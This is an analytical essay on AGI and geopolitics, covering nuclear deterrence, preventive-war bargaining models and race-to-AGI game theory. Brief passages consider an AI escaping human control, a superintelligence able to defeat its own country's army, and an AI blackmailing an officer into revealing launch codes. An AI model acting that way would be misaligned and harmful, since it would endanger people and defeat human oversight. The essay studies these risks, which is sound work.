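New weapons need factories. They also need thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with each other, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection. Even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to decide who gives up part of their budget to build it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that nobody can simulate weather, living bodies or societies precisely enough to replace every experiment, and that experiments and construction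 take time even when the designer is a machine. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would do the building, which would remove the shortage of labour. But robots would also have to build the first robot factories, which would take up some of the two or three years.

Iraq may also be a poor stand-in for China or the United States. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that competent enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose. Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940 was brilliant but risky, because French and British generals could have cut off the attackers if they had understood it sooner. An AI might find the best gamble available, but it could still fail. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and simple netting, and a weapon that gives one side a big advantage becomes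 the other side's preferred target.

The Gulf War led people to expect too much. In 1996, General Ronald Fogelman, the US Air Force chief of staff, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth. That period has ended, and mobile launchers can still evade detection.

Cyberattacks are the exception to much of this because they need no new factories. Weisiger regards them as the most plausible way for AGI to significantly outperform people. But he notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. The third premise therefore looks fairly strong for a lead of several years, but weak for a lead of a few months unless the leader can do most of the damage through software.

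### Destroying every launcher

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) ranks the question of whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence above all others, including which country gets AGI first. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence probably would break deterrence. He writes that better sensors could locate the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage the weapons, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

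Fearon thinks a lead in AI is very unlikely to give one state decisive power. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of the American population but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. A state's safety used to depend on how its army compared with its enemy's, but a nuclear state's safety depends on whether a few of its weapons can reach the enemy. A richer or cleverer enemy therefore gains little unless it can destroy nearly all of those weapons on the ground or stop nearly all of them in flight.

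To destroy all of a state's launchers, an attacker needs a near-certain chance of destroying each one. Suppose a state has 110 launchers and an attack destroys each with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is $p^{110}$. If $p$ is 0.99, this is only 33%. If $p$ is 0.999, it rises to 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance that the attacker loses at least one city. For 99% confidence of destroying them all, the attacker could miss only about one launcher in 11,000.

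The attacker would also have to know $p$, and perhaps Fearon's best point is that nobody can test such a plan. To be 95% sure that a method fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. No state can rehearse 3,000 times against a rival's real submarines. A state can run simulations, but these depend on its assumptions about the rival, and a superintelligent adviser would lack the same information.

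The defender has many cheap ways to make the attacker's task harder. Decoys multiply the targets. Commanders can choose routes by tossing a coin in private, so that even a very intelligent enemy can't predict them before the order goes out. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Fearon credits this suggestion to Andrew Lim. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

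Missile defence has a similar weakness, because a nuclear weapon doesn't have to arrive on a missile. Fearon asks why smugglers who can bring large quantities of drugs into a country couldn't also bring in small nuclear devices. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields there. An AI might one day detect every such attempt, but a government would have to be very sure that it could before risking a nuclear attack on its cities.

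### Geist on why better sensors may not be enough

To find the launchers, an attacker has to combine data from satellites, radar, sonar and other sources into one picture, a task known as sensor fusion. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that an attacker cannot rely on computers to do this well enough for a disarming strike, however powerful they become. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons.

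First, some of the data will be wrong, because a sensor is faulty or the enemy planted it. An analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore, but can't get it from the same data without already knowing which of it to trust. Adding more sensors doesn't remove this problem.

The second reason is computational complexity, which concerns how quickly the work grows with the size of a problem. If two sensors each detect 20 objects, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair up the detections. For two sensors, there is a fast method that avoids checking every pairing. For three or more, nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast in every case. If the target is a truck that moves every night, the answer is useful only if it arrives before the truck moves again.

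Lin admires the book but qualifies its result about complexity in two ways. The result covers the worst cases, and real battlefields may be easier. An approximate answer may also take far less computation than an exact one. Both are good points about ordinary battles, where finding most of the enemy's tanks is a success. They apply less to a disarming strike, because the attacker must find almost every launcher and the defender will try to make its forces as close to the worst case as it can.

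AI would also help the side that is hiding. A state knows its own forces better than its enemy does and can test its decoys against its own sensors before deploying them. Another review, Karadeniz's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), highlights Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", AI that would make a battlefield harder to understand. But the defender has to act in time, and during an intelligence explosion an attacker's sensors might improve faster than the defender could develop a new kind of submarine.

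### One failure that disables everything

The calculation with 110 launchers assumed that the fate of each is independent of the rest. In practice, they may all depend on one command system. If an attacker has a probability $q$ of disabling that system, and with it every launcher, the chance of complete success becomes

$$q + (1-q)\,p^{110}.$$

With $p$ at 0.99 and an even chance of disabling the command system, the figure rises from 33% to 67%. The attacker's failures might be linked as well. Suppose the attack can fail only because of a software fault that ruins all of it 1% of the time. Each launcher still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, but the attacker now also has a 99% chance of destroying them all. Treating the launchers as independent can therefore make a deterrent look much safer than it is.

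Fearon replies that an attacker could cut an enemy's communications only temporarily. The attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the enemy recovered, which brings back most of the original difficulty. He also expects states to air-gap their command systems more thoroughly (physically disconnect them from other networks) and to protect radio orders with random codes printed on paper. Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons use old, simple technology and are not on a network that an outsider could hack directly.

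These are good defences, but Weisiger goes too far in saying that AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap. People can carry malware across one, sometimes without knowing it. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and became public in 2010, reached machines that were not connected to the internet.

The defender can also remove single points of failure. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that if drones could easily kill a president, the country might give launch authority to more people. Other states might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. Like Perimeter, such steps protect the ability to retaliate but risk an accidental or unauthorized launch. AI could therefore make the deterrent much more dangerous for everybody even if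 it fails to defeat it.

### Limits that people can conceive of

Fearon and Geist can rule out only methods of attack that somebody has thought of, and a superintelligence might find others. In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and his colleague Alvin Moon try to answer this objection by looking for limits that would hold at any level of intelligence, such as those set by physics and computational complexity. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives chaos as another such limit. In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow until prediction becomes impossible, and no amount of intelligence can eliminate the errors.

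A commenter in the online discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* correctly replied that an AI could be far from omniscient and still have ample room to surpass people. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that such an AI would probably not break a hard limit, but might find an unexpected way to undermine the assumptions of a system that relies on one. For instance, no computer can guess a properly random code, but the code offers no protection if someone blackmails an officer into photographing it.

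Fearon compares arguments of this kind to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. For every defence, someone can imagine an AI that gets around it, up to an AI that controls the minds of generals. He grants that he has no defence against that, and says nuclear weapons might then not even be among the five worst problems. But he argues that if the discussion includes any capability that physics permits, the number of threats is infinite and no policy protects against them. The only rational course would then be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build such an AI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with its powers.

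This is a good reply to people who use unlimited hypotheses to justify a race, but it doesn't show that the hypotheses are false. Fearon also groups together some threats that are far more plausible than others. Controlling the minds of generals is fanciful, but human spies already blackmail generals, and a government can prepare for an AI that does this better without preparing for an all-powerful one.

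### What a lead could win without defeating the deterrent

A state with a large lead in AI might gain a lot even if its rivals could still retaliate. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to use them over Ukraine would not have been credible. A country with AGI might likewise win one proxy war after another without being deterred by its rivals' nuclear weapons. They think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its ability to police the rest of the world.

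Fearon makes a related distinction between a wrestling match and an auction. In a wrestling match, the stronger side wins even if it cares less about the prize. A serious crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by raising the risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more has an advantage that better drones do not cancel. Neither side bids very high over a marginal piece of territory, so better drones could determine who wins it. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and cannot bid in this way.

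The fourth premise is the weakest. Without it, a lead in AI lets a state influence its nuclear-armed rivals but not control them. Those rivals would still have a lot to lose, and one of them might wrongly believe its deterrent was about to fail. Fearon doubts a leader would coolly plan a disarming strike. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other has begun to think such a strike could work.

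## Why a shift in power could lead to preventive attack

In a preemptive attack, a leader strikes first because they think a rival is about to strike. A preventive attack is meant to stop a future shift in power that would leave the attacker in a worse position, and the attacker may not expect any violence from the rival for years. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out in his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection that the distinction can matter in law, because preemptive war may be legal while merely preventive war usually isn't. Katzke and Futerman call an attack on an unfinished superintelligence project preemptive, but it would normally count as preventive, because the project's owner would not yet have a superintelligence to attack with.

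### War as a failed bargain

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) set out the standard theory of why states fight. It starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would suffer damage worth 10 in the war. Each can then expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40, such as an even split. The theory has to explain why states sometimes fight instead of agreeing on such a division.

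States may go to war because they bluff about their strength or resolve, and so misjudge what the other side will accept. They may also fight because of the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Robert Powell developed this explanation in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites his work as the standard example of how a shift in power can make bargaining collapse even when both states have complete information. If that is right, better intelligence and franker talks can't always avert a preventive war, because the two sides may already understand each other perfectly.

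In a simplified example, the stake is again worth 100, but 10 of it is available now and the other 90 later. The declining state would win a war today with probability $p$ and a war later with probability $q$, and either war would reduce its payoff by $c$. The winner of a war today takes all 100, so attacking today is worth $100p - c$ to the declining state.

If the declining state waits, the most the rising state can give it today is the whole 10 that is due. Later, the rising state will concede only enough to avoid a war, which is what the declining state could expect from fighting at that point: $90q - c$, or nothing if that figure is negative. The declining state therefore attacks if

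$$100p - c > 10 + \max(0,\; 90q - c).$$

| Chance of winning now ($p$) | Chance of winning later ($q$) | Cost of war ($c$) | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 40 | 10 | Attacks |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 45 | 5 | 10 | Waits |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 10 | 40 | 40.5 | Waits |

Both sides should want to avoid the war in the top row. If the rising state could make a binding promise to hand over 35 of the later 90, the declining state would get 45 in all and the rising state 55. Both figures are higher than the 40 that each would expect from war, if the rising state also loses 10 by fighting. But once the balance has shifted, the declining state would lose more by fighting than it could hope to win, so nothing would stop the rising state from keeping all 90. The declining state expects this, so it attacks while its chances are still even.

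Whether the declining state attacks depends on the size of the expected shift and the cost of war. When war costs 10, the state attacks if its later chance of winning will fall below about 44%, a fairly small drop from 50%. When war costs more than 40, it does not attack, however far its chances will fall. Nuclear weapons can easily push the cost above that level, which is the main reason to expect peace between nuclear powers to survive even a large shift.

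But this protection can fail in two ways. First, the attacker may think retaliation is unlikely, which lowers the expected cost $c$. If nuclear retaliation would cost 900, a 5% chance of it adds 45 to $c$, but a 1% chance adds only 9. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might judge that it could keep a limited conventional or cyber attack on data centres from escalating to nuclear war. Second, the stake may grow. If it doubles to 200, with 20 due now, the state in the middle row attacks even at a cost of 45 (55 against 20). A government that expects a rival's AI to end its country's independence will put a very high value on the stake, and Patell and Guest think it might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent that loss.

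### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

The obvious remedy is for the state that is ahead to promise not to abuse its lead. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could credibly promise not to engage in "trampling", their term for using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival.

States usually make a promise credible by giving it in public, so that breaking it damages their reputation. Patell and Guest see two problems with this. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. An aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it. Second, American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it. Other governments normally punish bad faith in later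 dealings, but they can do this only if they still have some power.

The second problem is that intentions change. A rival might believe that the present American government is benign and still worry about the next one. It might also worry that the same officials would become more ambitious once dominance was within reach, since there is no record of how people behave with that much power.

Patell and Guest conclude that a promise of restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States will get such an advantage. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which a rival doubts that the advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to dominate others. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to hold only until then. This seems right for now, but the first two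 doubts would shrink if AI kept improving quickly, so the promise would be needed most when it was hardest to believe.

### What states did about nuclear programmes

The nearest precedent for a race to AGI is the spread of nuclear weapons, when rivals could often foresee a large shift in power. Rendall and colleagues note that states have resorted to preventive war because they feared a rival's decisive advantage. The record with nuclear weapons is more mixed.

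Only the United States had atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Before then, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, proposed that the West use its monopoly to demand that the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, and threaten war if it refused. Russell expected the Soviets to give in, but he was prepared for war if they did not, because he thought a war after both sides had the bomb would be far worse. The United States did not follow his advice. The formula above leaves out Russell's reason for acting early, because it treats both wars as equally bad. If the later war would be worse, an early attack looks better than the formula suggests.

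The Kennedy administration discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities, and in July 1963 its envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, had instructions to sound out Khrushchev about it. Khrushchev showed little interest. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack alone, and China tested one the next month. A State Department study had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change too little to justify the risk. In 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but no attack followed.

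Smaller countries have fared worse. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. Saddam Hussein then put many more people and much more money into a secret weapons programme, which lasted until the Gulf War of 1991. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several of Iran's nuclear scientists, and the United States then struck three sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran retaliated by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. American estimates of how long the attacks had delayed Iran's programme ranged from a few months to about two years.

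Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. When the target was a great power, even one without nuclear weapons, the stronger side discussed attacking but then accepted the shift in power. The strikes that were carried out delayed the targets' programs but did not end them, whereas the worked example assumes that the winner of a war takes everything. A strike that only delays a rival is worth less, unless the attacker is ready to repeat it. With AI, however, a one-year delay might be enough to change which side reaches advanced AI first, so permanent damage could matter less to an attacker.

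Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is an exception to this prudence. Japan's leaders knew that American industry was much larger than theirs, but they faced an oil embargo and expected the gap to grow. Mueller cites the attack as an example of strategic desperation leading a state into a disastrous war, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel the same desperation.

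### How likely an attack over AI is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), RAND's most direct study of the question, uses four variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well a preventive attack would work, how much it would harm the attacker, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The worked example leaves out the last variable and assumes that the rising state will take everything it can. A government that expects its rival to leave it more or less alone has much less reason to attack.

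Burdette and Demelash applied these variables to three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state seems more likely to attack in order to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

The formula suggests why the state with less to fear could be the more dangerous one. Suppose that war costs 45. A state whose chance of winning will fall from 50% to 10% waits, as in the table. If the chance will instead fall from 90% to 50%, the drop is just as large, but attacking is now worth 45 and waiting only 10. The state with the monopoly attacks because it would probably win. It would also know from its own experience what AGI can do, while a state without it would have to guess.

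The overall estimate is low partly because a government would find it hard to know when to attack. The Osirak reactor had an expected start date. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes the threshold to AGI as unknown and potentially unknowable, so a government would have no comparable date for judging when its last chance to attack had come. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The discouraging effect is probably stronger in ordinary years, since governments tend to put off decisions that could start a war, but it may not be in a year of alarming news about a rival's progress.

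Mueller also notes that the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. The possible targets include laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and the researchers themselves. Destroying one data centre would not accomplish much if the same company could train its next system in another. This protection would weaken if AI came to depend on a few irreplaceable sites, which would be much more tempting targets. In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes the RAND study's advice to disperse and harden data centres if the path to AGI turns out to depend on enormous ones.

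Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. Training a model kills no one, so an attacker would struggle to justify the attack to its own people, let alone to its allies. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a state might do so again if a rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

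China's leaders may also not want to attack. Mueller suggests that they might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and put them to better use. Bombing the laboratories would undermine that strategy, so China would have more reason to spy on them. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Katzke and Futerman likewise accept that a state that thinks it can win the race has less reason to attack, but this does little to support racing, because it means that victory is not assured.

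### Leaders act on what they believe

Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues think this lowers the risk of preventive war but also leaves governments unprepared for AI that escapes control. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, scepticism seems to be more common among influential people in China than in the United States, particularly about whether large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence.

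A leader can have reason to attack even if he isn't sure that power will shift. In the earlier example, where $p$ is 0.5, a leader might think his later chance of winning will either fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.5. If the losses from war are 30, attacking is worth 20, while waiting is worth 25 if the balance holds and 10 if it doesn't. Attacking is then better only if he thinks the shift is more than 33% likely. If the losses are 10, the threshold drops to about 14%. A rival might doubt three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that Washington would abuse it. A leader who gives each a 60% chance, and treats them as independent, would put the chance of all three at about 22%. That would justify attacking if the losses from war are 10, but not if they are 30.

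Sabotage and cyberattacks are more likely than open war. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would cost so little that even a tiny chance of success may make them worth trying. An attacker who expects to remain anonymous also has less reason to fear retaliation. Such attacks would probably do less damage than missiles, but the victim may still identify the attacker, and the conflict could escalate.

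Mueller argues that deterrence and stability depend less on how close AGI is than on how close decision-makers believe it is. A disarming strike with AI may be impossible, as Fearon thinks, but a government could still go to war because it believed that a rival was about to become capable of one. IAPS would presumably see a smaller gap between belief and reality, since its analysis assumes that China is a competent observer with good spies and that American projects are too poorly protected to keep them out. But even spies who stole a model or a set of test results couldn't find out whether the model could locate every submarine, because nobody in the United States would know either. Both governments would therefore largely have to rely on judgement about the question that matters most for nuclear deterrence.

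Americans have given their rivals plenty of reasons for fear. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and called the possible result an "eternal 1991". A reader in Beijing or Moscow might well take this as a plan. Amodei runs a private company, but that may not reassure them. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote.

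Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell what AGI could do for its army. He concedes that the American government has little influence over this, because companies and individuals have a strong incentive to make large claims to attract investment. Clark describes a related dilemma for anyone who advises governments. According to the RAND analysis, war is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, so warning them about powerful AI could make the world more dangerous. But keeping them ignorant seems worse, because they would eventually find out anyway, perhaps during a crisis and from someone who wanted them to attack.

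### Why Taiwan raises the danger

Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, which companies need to train and run AI. China claims the island, and the United States might fight to defend it. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would add to these tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Taiwan also weakens several reasons for thinking a preventive attack unlikely. The American AI industry is spread over a continent, but much of its chip supply passes through one island, which has no nuclear weapons. A blockade or a missile attack on Taiwan's factories would slow American AI without hitting American territory, so Chinese leaders might expect a milder response than if they had bombed a data centre in Texas. They could easily be wrong, since Washington might see the loss of the chips as a reason to fight. An attack on Taiwan would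 also come too late to stop an intelligence explosion that was already running on chips in American data centres. It would make more sense years earlier, but leaders would then have less evidence that there was anything to prevent.

A war over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI and then spread to the two sides' AI industries. Mueller notes that either side might threaten or attack the other's to pressure the enemy or weaken its economy and army. The side under attack would have trouble telling whether its rival wanted Taiwan, a lead in AI or both. If it suspected that its rival was using the war to get decisively ahead in AI, a settlement over the island would no longer be enough to make it stop fighting.

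## Why states and companies race, and what racing does to safety

A government that fears a rival's AI can attack it or try to build its own first, and companies have similar reasons to hurry. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, disputes the usual reasoning that if we don't build AGI, someone else will, and that would be worse. Racing can make AI less safe because testing a system and learning to control it take time, so an easy way to gain on a rival is to do less of both.

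### A race between two states

Suppose two states are each trying to build superintelligence first, and each can either work carefully or cut corners on safety. Winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both, and losing to a rival who keeps control of its system is worth $L$. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the risk of disaster is 5% if neither state cuts corners, 20% if one does and 30% if both do. If there is no disaster, a state that cuts corners alone has a 70% chance of winning, and in the other cases each state has a 50% chance. Against a careful rival, cutting corners is then worth 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3$L$) and working carefully is worth 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5$L$), so cutting corners is the better choice only if $L$ is below about 0.36.

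| Value of losing ($L$) | Both careful | Cutting corners alone | Careful alone | Both cut corners | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.240 | 0.350 | Cut corners, whatever the rival does |
| 0.45 | 0.689 | 0.668 | 0.492 | 0.508 | Do what the rival does |
| 0.6 | 0.760 | 0.704 | 0.576 | 0.560 | Be careful, whatever the rival does |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so each gets 0.35 instead of the 0.475 it would get if both were careful, and the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 30%. In the bottom row, losing is tolerable enough that neither state wants to take the extra risk. When losing is worth between about 0.36 and 0.52, each state prefers to do what the other does, whether that is being careful or cutting corners, so the outcome depends on trust.

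$L$ is mostly a political judgement about life in a world where the other side has won, and it can be negative. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. If the winner could credibly promise to leave the loser alone, $L$ would rise and the race would slow, but such promises are hard to make for the same reasons that make preventive attack tempting.

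### What competitors know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among $n$ teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to the other teams, where $e$ is the enmity between teams and equals $1-L$ in the earlier example. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When $\mu$ is high, capability decides most races, so a team gains little by lowering its safety level.

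Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The formulas give these risks of disaster:

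| Teams ($n$) | Enmity ($e$) | Importance of skill ($\mu$) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In a formal model of the race, more enmity between teams increases the danger, and so, in most cases, do more competitors. Surprisingly, more knowledge of the teams' capabilities does too. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting safety precautions would change the result. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team knows exactly how far ahead it is, and its safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, $e$. If the top two teams are nearly equal, the leader takes almost no precautions.

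The bottom row is a partial exception. When enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader that knows it is well ahead can slow down with little risk of being overtaken. But knowing no one's capability, not even one's own, is still the safest of the three.

This finding concerns knowledge of who is ahead, which anyone can now get from public leaderboards. It isn't a general argument for secrecy. The teams in the model already know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, whereas real developers have to find out, and they would probably be more careful if they learned of each other's accidents. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

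### When restraint can last

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give two countries a choice between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If either accelerates, both pay a cost $c$ for the added risk of catastrophe. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability $x$, which is less than one half. Against a rival that holds back, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to $1-x$, so it pays if

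$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

With $A$ at 100, $B$ at 20 and $x$ at 0.3, the left side is 16. If $c$ is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If $c$ is 20, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the countries need to agree on the better one. Restraint is never the best reply to an accelerating rival, because the model assumes that the first country to accelerate does all the harm to both. This assumption probably makes the race look harder to escape than it is. In the earlier example, a second corner-cutter raises the risk from 20% to 30%, which can be enough reason for a country to stay careful even if its rival does not.

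The size of $B$ also matters, because a country that can easily copy the leader's work loses less by coming second and so has less reason to hurry. Better security at American laboratories, which Aschenbrenner wants, would therefore widen the gap between $A$ and $B$ and intensify the race, even as it protected the American lead.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability $p$, and the countries earn something from ordinary progress in the meantime. Let $C$ be what each earns when both hold back, and $F$ what one earns by accelerating alone. If each country picks one policy and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when

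$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\bigl[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\bigr] < C - F.$$

With $c$ at 10 and the other numbers unchanged, restraint must yield about 0.7 more per round than acceleration if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 6 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI seems to get closer, at least while the prize outweighs the danger.

AI companies make money by releasing better models, so restraint probably earns less than acceleration ($F > C$) unless haste leads to costly accidents. The requirement for restraint is weaker if countries can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds, because each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. If AGI is far enough away, it is then enough that both earn more when both hold back than when both accelerate. But the threat works only if each can detect what the other is doing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the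 Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate as the race goes on, and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Most people who call for an American superintelligence project assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that, if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

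One danger of racing is a preventive attack on the leader. The leader gains little from racing if a rival can steal the results, but preventing theft gives the rival more reason to attack. A rival that still hoped to win might hold off, but the race would then have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

The leader could also lose control of what it builds. A system able to defeat every foreign army could defeat its own country's army too. A decisive advantage would require fast progress, which makes losing control more likely because engineers would have little time to replace control methods that had worked on a much weaker system.

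Even an obedient AI system could help its owners seize power at home. A project meant to protect liberal democracy could therefore end it, especially if haste and secrecy left Congress and the courts few chances to restrain the people running the project.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, the game in the middle row of the first table. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, so even very imperfect verification could be enough. But if racing alone were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50% sure, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Their conclusion therefore depends on racing alone being worth less to a state than mutual restraint.

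They defend this by assuming that states mainly want to survive and have little wish to dominate others. That may be true of many governments, but some would value dominance for its own sake. The argument about democracy is also least likely to persuade the people who make the decision. A president who expected to command the system might not see a loss, and the Chinese government has no liberal democracy to protect.

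Another example in the paper shows why both sides may still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build the system. If inspections lowered its estimate of the chance that China would build one to below 10%, it would hold back, even though the technology hadn't changed.

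Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race: being overtaken by the rival, starting a war, and losing human control over AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. They argue that a race makes the third more likely because it takes time and money from alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). It would also make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on that work, and secrecy would limit public debate about the risks.

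The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them did. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The problem is limited today because few organizations can afford the most advanced systems, but better algorithms will probably make such systems cheaper to build.

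### Spending a lead on safety

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be terrible for safety and concludes that the United States should make sure the race isn't close. A country with a two-year lead could use part of it for safety, for instance by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. A two-month lead would leave no margin for this. He thinks a treaty is fanciful, because governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see the advantage of building it first, and one that broke the treaty could pull ahead too quickly for the others to respond.

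The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports part of this. When everyone's capability is known, a leader with twice the lead is twice as careful, up to full safety. But in the model, chance determines the lead. A real country widens its lead by going faster, and a rival that notices may go faster too. The two could end up as far apart as before, with more powerful systems and less safety work done on them.

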